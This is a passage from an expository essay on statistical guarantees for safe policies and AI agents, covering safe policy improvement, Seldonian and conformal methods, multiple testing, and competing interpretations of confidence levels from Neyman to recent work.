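Here ρ(π) is the new policy's true performance and Λ is the method that produces the lower bound. The only source of randomness is D, the data the researcher will obtain, and the bound is random because it depends on D. The probability is the share of possible datasets for which the bound is at or below the true performance.

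The mistake is to put the observed data, d, in place of D:

Pr(ρ(π) ≥ Λ(π|d, δ)) ≥ 1 − δ

In the executive's case Λ(π|d, δ) is 0.8, so with δ = 0.05 the formula becomes Pr(ρ(π) ≥ 0.8) ≥ 0.95. The formula no longer contains anything random, so the probability in it must be either 1 or 0, not 0.95. It is 1 if the policy's true performance is 0.83, because the inequality inside the brackets is then true, and 0 if the true performance is 0.78, because the inequality is then false.

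Suppose the true value is 0.78, and a thousand researchers each collect their own dataset and apply the same method. On average, at least 950 of them will get a bound of 0.78 or lower. The executive's researcher is one of the others but cannot tell this from the data. Reporting 0.8 as a 95% confidence lower bound is still correct, because the 95% describes the method used to get the number. The wording that Thomas rules out expresses the second formula in words, though statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief do not accept the ban.

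Most readers could easily confuse the permitted wording with the forbidden one. Thomas introduces the method as a way to state, with 95% confidence, that a new policy will do no worse than the current one. This wording meets the dissertation's own standard because it uses the word "confidence". But an executive who has not read the two formulas will probably take it to mean that the policy has a 95% chance of doing at least as well.

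### Guarantees that also average over the next person

Some recent guarantees for policies contain only one percentage. They come from conformal methods, which assess a new case by its rank among past ones. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use data from a randomized experiment to learn a rule for deciding whom to treat. They count a person as harmed if the person's outcome is worse under the rule than it would have been without treatment. Their guarantee is

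Pr(the next person is harmed) ≤ α

and they state that the probability is over both the experimental data and the next person.

In a simple version of the method, a model predicts how likely each person is to do well if treated. When a new person arrives, the method counts the treated people in the experiment who did badly even though the model rated them at least as highly as the newcomer. It adds one to this count, divides by the number of treated people plus one, and treats the newcomer if the result is at most α. With 399 treated people and α = 2.5%, the newcomer is treated if the count is nine or fewer. The guarantee holds even if the model predicts poorly, because the newcomer comes from the same population as the people in the experiment and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

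The refund certificate gives separate figures for the share of episodes and the share of tests, but Jin and Egami's α averages over both. Each possible set of experimental data would lead to a rule with its own harm rate, and the guarantee limits the average of those rates. The average would be 2.5% if every rule harmed 2.5% of people, but also if 95% of datasets led to rules that harmed nobody and the other 5% led to rules that harmed half of people. With plenty of data, the rates should be much closer together than in the second case, but the guarantee does not require this.

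This matters when an organization applies a rule many times. Jin and Egami point out that if the organization treats m new people, the expected number harmed is at most mα, or 25 in a thousand at α = 2.5%. But the same learned rule applies to all thousand people, so if the experimental data were misleading, the error affects all of them and later cases will not balance it out.

They applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, while a control group had a neutral conversation with it. They counted a belief score below 50 afterwards as a good outcome. They set α at 2.5% and tested their rules on 667 participants. One rule selected 605 of them for the persuasive conversation, with an estimated harm rate of 2.47%, compared with 3.92% if everyone had received it. No participant had both conversations, so no one can observe the harm directly,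 and these figures estimate an upper bound on it.

Jin and Egami conclude that treating everyone violates the limit and that their rule keeps to it, but the data do not settle either point. The 3.92% figure is a ceiling, so the true rate could be under 2.5%. The estimate for their rule has a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points, which would put a 95% upper bound at roughly 4%. Their theorem does not guarantee that this rule keeps to the limit, because it limits only the average over all the rules the procedure might have learned, and the organization would be using this one.

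Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) offer a similar guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* for moving an agent from an existing safe policy toward a more ambitious one. They limit how much more often the agent may take any action than the safe policy would. They then relax the limit step by step, using weighted data from the safe policy to estimate the risk, and stop before the estimate exceeds α. They say this controls risk on average over contexts and draws of the data. In their view, this is useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular context.

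An averaged guarantee is also less conservative. In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of a language model's answers to medical questions. They compared a method that limits the average share of false claims with an older one, Learn Then Test, which limits that share with high probability over the data. Learn Then Test discarded more true claims at the same nominal limit, which they attribute to the concentration inequalities it relies on.

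Their theorem for policies allows the risk to exceed α by an amount that depends on how much the chosen limit would change if one data point were replaced. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the researchers approximate them. In the 2015 paper's terms, the theorem gives the kind of guarantee a safe algorithm has, but the program they ran is closer to semi-safe.

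## Why a reliable procedure can return bad policies

An algorithm can be safe even if every policy it returns is bad. Thomas proves this in the dissertation with a deliberately useless algorithm that ignores its data. It returns "No Solution Found" with probability 1 − δ and some policy with probability δ. It therefore returns a bad policy with probability at most δ, which meets the definition of a safe algorithm. If the user asks for a level of performance that no policy can reach, every policy it returns will be bad.

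A user who receives a policy from a safe algorithm therefore cannot conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy is good. Thomas's correct reading is that with confidence 1 − δ the algorithm will return either nothing or a good policy. The guarantee limits the probability of two things happening together:

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy, and that policy is bad) ≤ δ

Users usually want to know how often a returned policy is bad. That share is the probability above divided by the return rate, which is the probability that the algorithm returns any policy at all. It can therefore be no higher than δ divided by the return rate. For the useless algorithm with δ = 5%, that limit is 5%/5%, or 100%. In one experiment, Thomas's real algorithms returned a policy in every trial once they had 5,000 trajectories. With a return rate near 100%, a safe algorithm's limit is close to 5%.

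Thomas changed the method's name from "high confidence policy improvement" in the 2015 paper to "safe policy improvement" in the dissertation, because the old name wrongly implied that the method would improve the policy with high confidence. An older algorithm, conservative policy iteration, does guarantee this if the current policy is far enough from the best one. But Thomas found that it needed more data to make one improvement in a small grid than the newer methods needed to get close to the best policy.

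The weaker guarantee is still useful to someone who has a fallback. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) studies recommendations that come with an upper limit on the loss they will cause, where the limit is correct with probability at least 1 − α. When the limit is low, either the loss is low or an event of probability at most α has occurred. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the user has a safe default with a known loss of C. If the user adopts a recommendation only when its limit is at most C, the average loss is at most C + α(1 − C). With C = 0.2 and α = 5%, this bound is 0.24. The useless algorithm could produce this worst case by recommending a disaster 5% of the time and leaving the default in place otherwise. The average loss would stay low because the user would rarely adopt a recommendation, but every recommendation they did adopt would be a disaster.

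### A bound for one policy

Unlike the useless algorithm, Thomas's own uses a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to calculate a lower bound on that policy's performance. Because the algorithm fixes the candidate before testing it, the result is an ordinary 95% confidence lower bound for that policy, and the user may report it as one. Thomas warns against inferring too much from the fact that an algorithm is safe, but this warning does not make the bound invalid.

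The useless algorithm has a low overall error rate but provides no bound. A tester who tests one policy and deploys it whatever the result could have a valid bound without a low overall error rate.

The bound's 95% confidence level covers every test, including those that end without a certificate, so the tester can't infer from it what share of certificates are wrong. If every refund agent tested has a harm rate of 1.2%, each has about a 2.7% chance of getting through 300 episodes without harm. When that happens, the tester's upper bound is 0.99%, which is too low. After any other result, the upper bound is above 1.2% and therefore correct. The bound is then correct in 97.3% of tests, but the tester issues certificates only in the remaining 2.7%, and all of them are wrong.

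### How many certificates are wrong

In practice, some agents that reach a tester will be good. Suppose bad agents have a harm rate of 1.2% and good ones 0.5%, and the tester gives each of 10,000 agents the usual test of 300 episodes. A good agent passes about 22.2% of the time.

| | 90% of agents are bad | 10% of agents are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agents that pass | 241 of 9,000 | 27 of 1,000 |
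| Good agents that pass | 222 of 1,000 | 2,001 of 9,000 |
| Certificates issued | 463 | 2,028 |
| Share of certificates that are wrong | 52% | 1.3% |
| Wrong certificates as a share of all tests | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The tester follows the same procedure in both columns and can truthfully state 95% confidence on every certificate. Wrong certificates make up well under 5% of all tests, but when most of the agents are bad, a certificate is more likely to be wrong than right.

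The share of wrong certificates depends on how developers produce their agents, which the tester may know nothing about. A developer who trains agents to close cases quickly, without regard for refund rules, will probably send the tester more bad agents than one who trains against wrongful refunds. The share of wrong certificates is a frequency, which someone could count if they knew the agents' true harm rates. It isn't a personal credence, though someone who has to guess it may rely on one.

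The share of certificates that are wrong also depends on how often good agents pass. A test of 1,000 episodes that allows up to four harmful ones keeps the permitted error at 5%, so the stated confidence does not change. Good agents now pass 44% of the time and bad ones 0.7%. If 90% of agents are bad, the share of certificates that are wrong falls from 52% to 13%.

Factories that inspect samples from batches of goods face a similar problem. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) adds Bayesian risks to the classical risks of such inspections, to also account for how good the batches are likely to be before inspection. The producer and the consumer can start from different assumptions about batch quality, which also seems realistic for AI developers and their customers.

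### Testing many candidates

A developer can raise the chance that a bad agent passes by testing many agents and keeping whichever one does. Suppose the developer trains twenty versions of the refund agent, all with a harm rate of 1.2%, and tests each on its own 300 episodes. Each version has a 2.7% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.973^20, or about 42%. If the developer publishes only the successful test, the manager cannot tell from the certificate whether other agents were tested.

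The same thing happens when an algorithm searches for a policy. Thomas and colleagues consider an algorithm that tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, but an error in either test can make the algorithm return a bad policy, so its error rate can be as high as 2δ. A real search may consider thousands of policies. Thomas tried the obvious approach of using all the data both to find the policy with the highest lower bound and to compare that bound with the threshold. In preliminary experiments, its error rate was much too high. Thomas compares this approach to a scientist using some data to form a hypothesis and then testing the hypothesis on the same data.

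One remedy is to make each test stricter. Under the Bonferroni correction, a tester with twenty candidates divides the permitted 5% error equally among them, which leaves 0.25% for each test. Each agent then needs 597 clean episodes instead of 299. The chance of passing any bad agent is back below 5%, but an agent with a harm rate of 0.5% now has only a 5% chance of passing.

Choosing one candidate first and testing it on new data often takes fewer episodes. The developer could run 100 trial episodes with each agent, pick the one that does least harm, and test only that agent on 300 new episodes. This takes 2,300 episodes in all, compared with 11,940 for the stricter tests. The trial episodes must not count toward the 300, because the developer picked the agent for doing well in them. If the agent fails, the developer can't simply test the runner-up, since that would again be testing several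 candidates and keeping a winner.

A third approach uses all the data to calculate bounds that are correct for every candidate at once. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each policy's estimated benefit and chooses the policy with the highest result. It sets the multiple so that, with 95% confidence, none of these lower bounds is too high, which means the bound for the chosen policy is also correct, however the user chose it. If errors follow a bell curve, the multiple is about 1.64 for a single policy and about 2.80 for twenty policies with independent errors. For twenty policies whose errors tend to move together, it is smaller than 2.80.

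Their rule can reject the policy with the best estimate. Suppose policy A has estimated performance of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.08, and policy B has 0.76 with a standard error of 0.02. With two policies, the lower bound is the estimate minus about 1.95 standard errors, which gives 0.64 for A and 0.72 for B. The rule therefore chooses B and reports 0.72. It always reports a policy with a bound, so in the long run at least 95% of its reports are correct. But a user who acts only on reports above some threshold is selecting again, and the 95% does not apply to those reports.

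### Testing until the policy passes

A tester can get the same misleading result from a single agent by repeating the test. An agent with a harm rate of 1.2% has about a 24% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. If the tester restarts the count after every harmful episode and waits for 300 clean ones in a row, any agent with a harm rate below 100% will eventually pass, and this one will take about 3,000 episodes on average.

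Extending a test is a less obvious form of the same mistake. A test of 473 episodes can allow one harmful episode, so a tester who sees one in 300 may be tempted to run another 173. If a second harmful episode occurs, the tester could extend the test to 628, which can allow two. Each test would be valid if the tester had planned it from the start. But an agent with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes the original test 4.9% of the time, 7.5% if the tester is willing to extend it once, and 9.3% if the tester is willing to extend it twice. With no limit on extensions, the agent would eventually pass.

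Testers who want to look at results as they come in can use a test that is valid whenever they stop. In one such test, a score starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by 0.995/0.99 after each clean episode and by 0.5 after each harmful one, and issues a certificate if it ever reaches 20. Each multiplier is the outcome's probability at a harm rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not rise on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty.

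An agent with a perfect record needs 595 episodes to pass this test, about twice as many as the original test requires, and each harmful episode adds about 138. In return, the tester can check the score after every episode and continue as long as the budget allows. An agent with a harm rate of 0.5% will eventually pass, after about 1,900 episodes on average, but would fail the original test 78% of the time. The score is an e-value, a quantity that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. Andrews and Chen extend their certified decisions to e-values when losses have no upper limit.

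Developers also need to test again when they update a policy. Thomas and colleagues designed an algorithm called Daedalus that repeatedly collects new data, proposes a policy and tests it. In each round, the probability of accepting a bad policy is at most δ. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one is at most kδ. (The dissertation corrects the 2015 paper, which gives a bound of 2δ for any number of rounds.) With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so it no longer limits the chance that a bad policy was accepted at some point.

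"High Confidence Policy Improvement" recommends Daedalus2, a version of its algorithm that reuses old test data in later rounds. This makes the tests larger, but the paper's proof no longer applies once the policy has changed, because earlier test results have influenced which policies the algorithm proposes. The paper argues that the resulting bias is small compared with the caution built into its bounds. The measured error rates support this, with no errors in the grid and marketing experiments and a rate below 0.6% in mountain car. But the marketing results came from only ten runs, so they are weak evidence that errors are rare.

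### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 method guards against only one kind of bad result, which is a policy whose performance falls below a threshold. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the guarantee to constraints that the user chooses. They call algorithms with this guarantee Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behavior and is above zero when a solution is unacceptable. For the refund agent, g could be the harm rate minus 1%. The algorithm, a, must then satisfy

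Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns from the dataset D. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returns anything is trivially Seldonian. The designer has to discourage this by also valuing algorithms that return useful solutions.

Their supplement explains why they constrain the algorithm instead of each solution. They reject requiring each solution to be acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ, because that probability could only be 1 or 0, as with the executive's bound. They then consider allowing only solutions that the data support with enough confidence, which is close to the 2015 definition of a safe policy. But an algorithm that chooses freely among all such solutions can have an error rate as high as δ multiplied by the number of possible solutions, which is 100% for twenty policies and δ = 5%.

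A serious limitation of the 2015 definition is that a policy's bound can clear the threshold even when the policy is very likely to be bad, if an algorithm searched through enough policies to find it. Whether the data support a policy therefore depends partly on how someone chose it, which a reader cannot learn from the policy or its test results.

*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, describes the usual design. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and another for a single safety test. The guarantee holds however the algorithm chooses the candidate, as long as it doesn't use the safety data to do so. Careless selection only makes the candidate more likely to fail the test, so the algorithm looks for candidates that it predicts will pass. These predictions tend to be overconfident, so the designers double the margin of error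 when predicting, a step they call a "hack".

In one experiment, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, on average. The researchers then required the average errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with 95% confidence, and their algorithms kept the difference small. These algorithms were quasi-Seldonian, which means much the same as semi-safe.

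The researchers also predicted whether students' grades would be above 3.0, using five definitions of fairness. For each definition, they plotted how often each algorithm broke the constraint and how often it returned a solution. Plotting both is good practice, because an algorithm that almost always returns nothing also rarely breaks the constraint. Their own algorithm returned solutions with a reasonable amount of data, and two existing fairness methods each broke at least one of the five constraints.

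In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the design to three small language models. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping the estimated cost well below a set limit. Finally, they calculate an upper bound on the average cost over a separate set of prompts, and return the language model only if the bound is within the limit. The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, so a harmful language model can pass if the cost model scores harmful responses too low. The average can also be within the limit when a few responses are very harmful, if most are harmless.

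Chittepu and colleagues state their theorem correctly, as a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe solution. But they write that if a model passes the test, it "is likely to behave safely once deployed". This does not follow. If nearly all the candidate models were unsafe, most of those that passed could be unsafe too, as Thomas, one of the coauthors, had pointed out ten years earlier. The tutorial makes the same mistake when it concludes that a candidate with a low enough bound is acceptable "with high probability".

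### Choosing and testing on the same data

When the differences between policies are small, setting data aside for a final test can leave the algorithm with nothing to return, because the policy that looks best in one half of the data may look unremarkable in the other. Correcting for thousands of candidates makes every bound much wider. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes safe noisy policy learning, a method that uses the whole dataset both to choose a policy and to calculate its bounds.

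The method first makes a shortlist. For each candidate policy, it calculates lower bounds on how well the policy meets the user's constraints and takes the lowest. It adds random noise to this number and shortlists the policy if the result is above a random threshold, stopping when the shortlist reaches a set size. It then calculates new bounds for the shortlisted policies, using a somewhat smaller permitted error, and returns the policy with the highest estimated benefit among those that meet every constraint. If none do, it keeps the existing policy.

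The noise limits how much the shortlist can overfit to one dataset. Replacing a single record would change the probability of any particular shortlist by at most a small, known factor. The shortlist can therefore be tested almost as if it had been chosen without looking at the data, with a small correction for the difference. With the settings that Cho and colleagues used, this correction lowers the permitted error from 10% to about 8%. The method still has to correct for every policy on the shortlist, but not for all the original candidates.

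The new method was tested on data from a technology company that was deciding which users should receive text messages. There were 2,949 candidate policies, and the company wanted to keep more users without raising its messaging costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and bounds that are valid for any sample size, the new method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of simulated runs, compared with at most 34% for data splitting and the Bonferroni correction.

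The noisy method lost its advantage when the differences between policies were easier to detect. In a simulation with 500 candidates, the Bonferroni correction returned a new policy in 63% of runs, while the noisy method did so in 19%. Cho and colleagues designed the noisy method for large sets of policies with weak signals, and the results suggest that simpler methods are a better choice in other cases.

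Their theorem limits the share of all runs in which the method returns an unacceptable policy. In the experiments, however, they measured errors only among the runs that returned a new policy, which gives the share of certificates that are wrong. This share was zero throughout for the new method, but it reached 44% in small samples for one version of data splitting, although the permitted error was 10%. They attribute the 44% to approximate bounds that are unreliable with so little data, which may well be right. But 44% would be possible even if the bounds worked perfectly. If that version returned a new policy in only a fifth of runs, it would have returned an unacceptable one in about 9% of all runs, which is within the limit.

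## Whether a finished test supports a probability

Thomas and colleagues define a safe policy in terms of belief, but they decide which policies qualify using frequentist methods, whose guarantees apply to repeated tests. The shop's manager has one refund agent and one test. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what someone can conclude from a 95% confidence level after a single test, and Thomas took one side by refusing to attach a probability to the executive's bound.

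### Neyman's rule of behavior

The theory behind the 95% comes largely from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. His *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) defines probability as the share of possible cases in a set that have some property. If the set has only one member, the probability must be 0 or 1. One example is the average income of Londoners in 1935. There was only one such figure, so asking for the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 had no practical meaning, even if nobody knew the figure. Neyman also did not know the 1,000th decimal of π, but that did not make it random.

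To estimate a value, the statistician collects data, calculates limits by a method with the chosen confidence level, and states that the true value lies between them. Someone who always uses a 99% level will be correct in about 99% of cases in the long run. Neyman asks whether, once the limits turn out to be 1 and 2, there is a 99% probability that the true value lies between them, and writes that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

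So Neyman would let the manager say outright that the agent's harm rate is below 0.994%, without attaching a probability to the claim. But the manager would not be expressing a belief. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, quote a 1941 paper in which Neyman explains that users of the method "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that the true value was inside the limits.

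Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, extends this to research in general. He argues that when scientists accept or reject a hypothesis, they are deciding to act in a certain way, which is an act of will, rather than reasoning from the data to a conclusion. He calls this inductive behavior, and objects to any formula for how strongly people should believe something. Beliefs are personal, and people's actions also depend on what is at stake. Neyman was firmly convinced that his flights would not crash, but he bought accident insurance. A manager could likewise be sure that the refund agent is good and still cap the refunds it can approve.

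The stakes also affect the design of a test. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, discusses a food additive that may cause cancer. The manufacturer may most want to avoid condemning a harmless additive, while the customer most wants to avoid clearing a dangerous one. The refund test prioritizes the customer's concern, since it rejects most good agents with a harm rate of 0.5% in order to stop bad ones. The developer of a good agent might reasonably ask for a different test.

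Neyman's argument shows that a frequentist cannot attach a 95% probability to a finished bound, but leaves open whether someone with another theory of probability can. Neyman accepted in his 1937 paper that several theories of probability may be legitimate even if they contradict one another. Under Harold Jeffreys's theory, in which probability measures reasonable belief, the answer to the question about London incomes could be any fraction between 0 and 1.

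The rule is also hard to follow, and Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, gives an example of Neyman breaking it. In a 1961 paper on clusters of galaxies, Neyman and three colleagues report "strong evidence" that some clusters are unstable, and put the chance of error in saying so at less than one in a hundred. Lehmann concludes that Neyman went too far in denying that a test result has any bearing on what people think.

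### Evidence about one agent

Ronald Fisher, Neyman's rival, wanted statistics to support reasoning from a sample to a population. Lehmann reports that Fisher presented likelihood as "a measure of rational belief" for this purpose at a Royal Statistical Society meeting in December 1934. The likelihood of a harm rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate is true. For 300 clean episodes, the likelihood is 22% at a harm rate of 0.5% and 4.9% at a rate of 1%. Fisher's approach would therefore let the manager say that the data favor 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 4.5.

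Likelihood ranks the possible harm rates without assigning them probabilities. In a passage that Neyman quotes, Fisher writes that likelihood measures "our order of preference among different possible populations" but does not obey the laws of probability. Here a harm rate of zero ranks highest, because an agent that never causes harm is certain to have a clean record. But few people would conclude from 300 conversations that the agent will never pay a wrongful refund.

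Fisher also proposed fiducial probability, which does attach a probability to the unknown quantity. Applied to the clean record, it would turn the 95% confidence bound into a 95% probability that the harm rate is below 0.994%. But Fisher confined the argument to continuous measurements, so it would not strictly apply to a count of harmful episodes. Fiducial probability never won wide acceptance, and Neyman calls it "a conglomeration of mutually inconsistent assertions" in the 1977 paper.

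Others kept Neyman's mathematics but interpreted it differently. In *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, Birnbaum (1977) distinguishes deciding to do something from deciding that something is so. A lamp manufacturer who withholds a faulty batch is deciding to act. A geneticist who reports that two genes lie on the same chromosome is deciding that the evidence for this is strong. Neyman's account suits the manufacturer, but Birnbaum thinks most scientists use the methods as the geneticist does. Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of testing with Neyman, told Birnbaum that his own "outlook as a practising statistician would have been what you term evidential".

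Birnbaum judges the strength of a test result by both of the test's error rates. If a test rejects hypothesis A in favor of B, he calls the result strong evidence for B when the test rejects A only 6% of the time if A is true, and rejects B only 8% of the time if B is true. If both rates are 50%, the result is no more informative than a coin toss. His principle is that strong evidence for B should be improbable if A is true and much more probable if B is true.

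By this standard, the refund certificate is moderate evidence. If A is a harm rate of 1% and B is a rate of 0.5%, the agent passes 4.9% of the time under A and 22% of the time under B. On the longer test of 1,000 episodes, with four harmful ones allowed, it passes about 3% of the time under A and 44% under B. A pass on the longer test is therefore much better evidence that the agent is good, although both certificates have the same 95% confidence level. Failing the 300-episode test is almost no evidence that the agent is bad, because an agent with a harm rate of 1% fails 95% of the time and one with a rate of 0.5% still fails 78% of the time.

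Birnbaum would therefore let the manager say that there is some evidence for this agent, and report the error rates so that others can judge how strong that evidence is. He admits that his grades of evidence have no precise theory behind them, and does not claim that anyone could supply one.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to make the idea more exact with a measure called severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. If the agent's harm rate were 1% or more, the test would have had at least a 95.1% chance of showing some harm, so "below 1%" passes with a severity of 95.1%. The severity is 78% for "below 0.5%" and only 26% for "below 0.1%". Mayo would let the manager say that the test would very probably have revealed harm if the agent's harm rate were 1% or more. She would warn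 against concluding that the rate is below 0.1%, although the clean record is compatible with that claim too.

Severity is not the probability that a claim is true. The claim that the harm rate is below 0.5% has a severity of 78%, and the opposite claim, that it is 0.5% or more, has a severity of zero because no result could fit it worse than a clean record. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%, but these severities add up to only 78%.

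Severity also depends on how the tester ran the test. If the tester restarted the count after every harmful episode, even a very harmful agent would eventually pass, so a pass would have no severity. Of these approaches, Mayo's seems the most useful to a manager because it connects the reliability of the test to a particular claim about the agent, though it does not give the manager a credence.

### The lost submarine

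A confidence level can also be a poor guide to a particular result even when the method works as intended. Morey and colleagues show this with an example statisticians have used for decades. A submarine 10 meters long lies on the seabed, with a rescue hatch halfway along it. It releases two bubbles, each equally likely to come from any point along its length. The rescuers see where the bubbles surface and must work out where the hatch is.

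One method is to say that the hatch lies between the two bubbles. Whichever side of the hatch the first bubble comes from, the second has a 50% chance of coming from the other side. So wherever the submarine is, the interval between the bubbles contains the hatch half the time, which makes it a 50% confidence interval.

Now suppose the bubbles surface more than 5 meters apart. Each half of the submarine is 5 meters long, so the bubbles must have come from different halves, and the hatch must be between them. The rescuers can be certain of this, although the method's confidence level is still 50%.

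If the bubbles are close together, the interval is much less reliable. Suppose they surface at the 4-meter and 6-meter marks on a line. The hatch is within 5 meters of each, so it must be between the 1-meter and 9-meter marks. The interval between the bubbles covers 2 of those 8 meters. Among pairs of bubbles 2 meters apart, the interval contains the hatch 25% of the time. For bubbles d meters apart, up to 5, the share is d/(10 − d).

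| Distance between bubbles | Share of spans that cover the hatch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5% |
| 2 m | 25% |
| 2.5 m | 33% |
| 4 m | 67% |
| more than 5 m | 100% |

In a quarter of all pairs, the bubbles are more than 5 meters apart, and the interval between them always contains the hatch. The intervals from the other three quarters contain it a third of the time on average, which brings the overall rate to 50%. The narrowest intervals look the most precise but are the least likely to contain the hatch. *A parable on confidence intervals* (2014), a blog post about the same example, points out that rescuers who see two bubbles very close together should be fairly sure that the hatch is not between them.

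Morey and colleagues define the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy as assuming that a finished interval has the same probability of being right as the method that produced it. The submarine is a clear case, because the rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are, and that makes 50% the wrong figure to act on. A finished interval may still have a useful probability, since the 25% is also a frequency, counted over submarines whose bubbles surface 2 meters apart.

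### Confidence as a forecast

Scott Lee (2026) builds on this point in *Confidence as Forecast*, arguing that people have confused three levels of coverage. At the first level, a finished interval either covers the true value or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1. At the second, the method has a rate of coverage over repeated use, such as 95%. At the third, a person who does not know whether a particular interval covers the true value can still forecast whether it does, using whatever information they have. Lee takes "confidence" to mean this forecast.

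To find the best forecast, Lee scores it. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q that an interval is correct, and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if it is and q² if it is not. If the method is correct with probability c, the average penalty is

c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

The forecaster cannot change c(1 − c), but can reduce the rest of the average penalty to zero by choosing q = c. For a 95% method, someone who always forecasts 95% has an average penalty of 0.0475 per interval, and someone who always says that the interval is correct, as in Neyman's third step, has an average penalty of 0.05. For the submarine, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.5. Choosing q = c is also best under every other strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any penalty whose average is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability. So 1 − δ is the best forecast for someone who must give the same one every time.

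Lee proves that a forecaster who has seen the data can do better than 1 − δ if some feature of the data divides the intervals into groups whose coverage is the same whatever the true value is. The distance between the bubbles is such a feature. When they are 2.5 meters apart, for example, the interval between them covers the hatch a third of the time, wherever the submarine lies. In Lee's simulations, forecasts based on the distance cut the average penalty from 0.25 to about 0.12. Lee calls the condition "a very strong assumption" that most real problems will not meet, and recommends going back to 1 − δ where it fails.

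This is a good reply to the submarine example, since it gets the right answer without assuming anything about where the submarine is likely to be. Lee's argument against Neyman is weaker. Lee describes a game with three cups, one of which hides the winning ticket. The player picks a cup, the host removes a losing one from the other two, and the player may then switch. Switching wins two thirds of the time, and staying wins one third. Lee thinks a follower of Neyman would have no reason to switch, because the player's cup either wins or does not. But Neyman tells people to choose rules by how often they succeed, so a follower of Neyman would switch without forecasting anything about this particular cup.

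### A forecast for one certificate

Lee's scoring argument assumes that the method's coverage is exactly 1 − δ, whatever the truth is. For the refund test, 95% is only the minimum, and the actual coverage depends on the agent's harm rate. The best constant forecast is therefore between 95% and 100%, but nobody can say where without knowing that rate.

With no harm in 300 episodes, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.994%. Suppose the tester repeated the test many times on the same agent and looked only at the clean results. Each would give the same bound, which would be correct every time if the true harm rate is 0.5% and wrong every time if it is 1.2%. Given a clean result, coverage is therefore either 0 or 1, depending on the harm rate, which the test was meant to find out.

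Lee's condition for refining the forecast requires the coverage in each group to be the same whatever the true value is. For clean tests, the coverage varies with the true value about as much as it can. The chance that the submarine's bubbles surface 2 meters apart is the same wherever the hatch is, so the rescuers can use the distance without knowing the hatch's location. But the number of harmful episodes depends on the harm rate, and that number is the only part of the record that affects the upper bound.

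Lee's advice in such cases is to forecast 1 − δ. No other forecast based on the result does better for every possible harm rate, and Lee notes that choosing among them would require something like a prior. That is true, but 95% is still not a good forecast for the manager, who sees a certificate only when the agent has passed. The squared error of a 95% forecast is 0.0025 if the agent is good and 0.9025 if it is bad. In the earlier example, in which 90% of agents were bad, the average error per certificate would be 0.47. Always forecasting 50%, which requires no information about the agents, would give an error of 0.25.

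In a companion paper, *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) defends the 95% in another way. Lee observes that if a test can produce only a limited number of results, the same interval will eventually recur. An observer who remembers it knows its limits in advance, yet the new test's probability under the model is still 95%. Lee concludes that knowing the limits does not force the probability to 0 or 1. The refund test suggests the opposite, because each time the bound of 0.994% recurred for the same agent, it would be either always right or always wrong, so the 95% does not describe those occasions.

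The companion paper also compares a finished interval to a medical test. A patient with a fever tests positive for flu. The test detects 75% of flu cases and is negative for 98% of people without flu. Among patients like this one, 10% have flu. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have flu, and 75 of them test positive. Of the 900 without flu, 18 test positive. So 75 of the 93 patients who test positive, or 81%, have flu.

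This patient already either has flu or does not, just as the refund agent is already good or bad. A doctor who refused to give a probability for that reason would be of little use, and Lee is right that a probability can be useful to someone who does not know a fact, even if the fact is already settled. But the 81% depends on the 10% rate of flu among such patients as well as on the test's accuracy. If only 1% of them had flu, the figure would fall to about 27% with the same test accuracy.

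A pass in the refund test corresponds to a positive flu test, and the 95% confidence level corresponds to the 98% of healthy people whom the flu test clears. The 81% corresponds to the share of certificates that are right. The manager cannot work out that share from a certificate that gives only the threshold, the record and the confidence level.

### Which long run?

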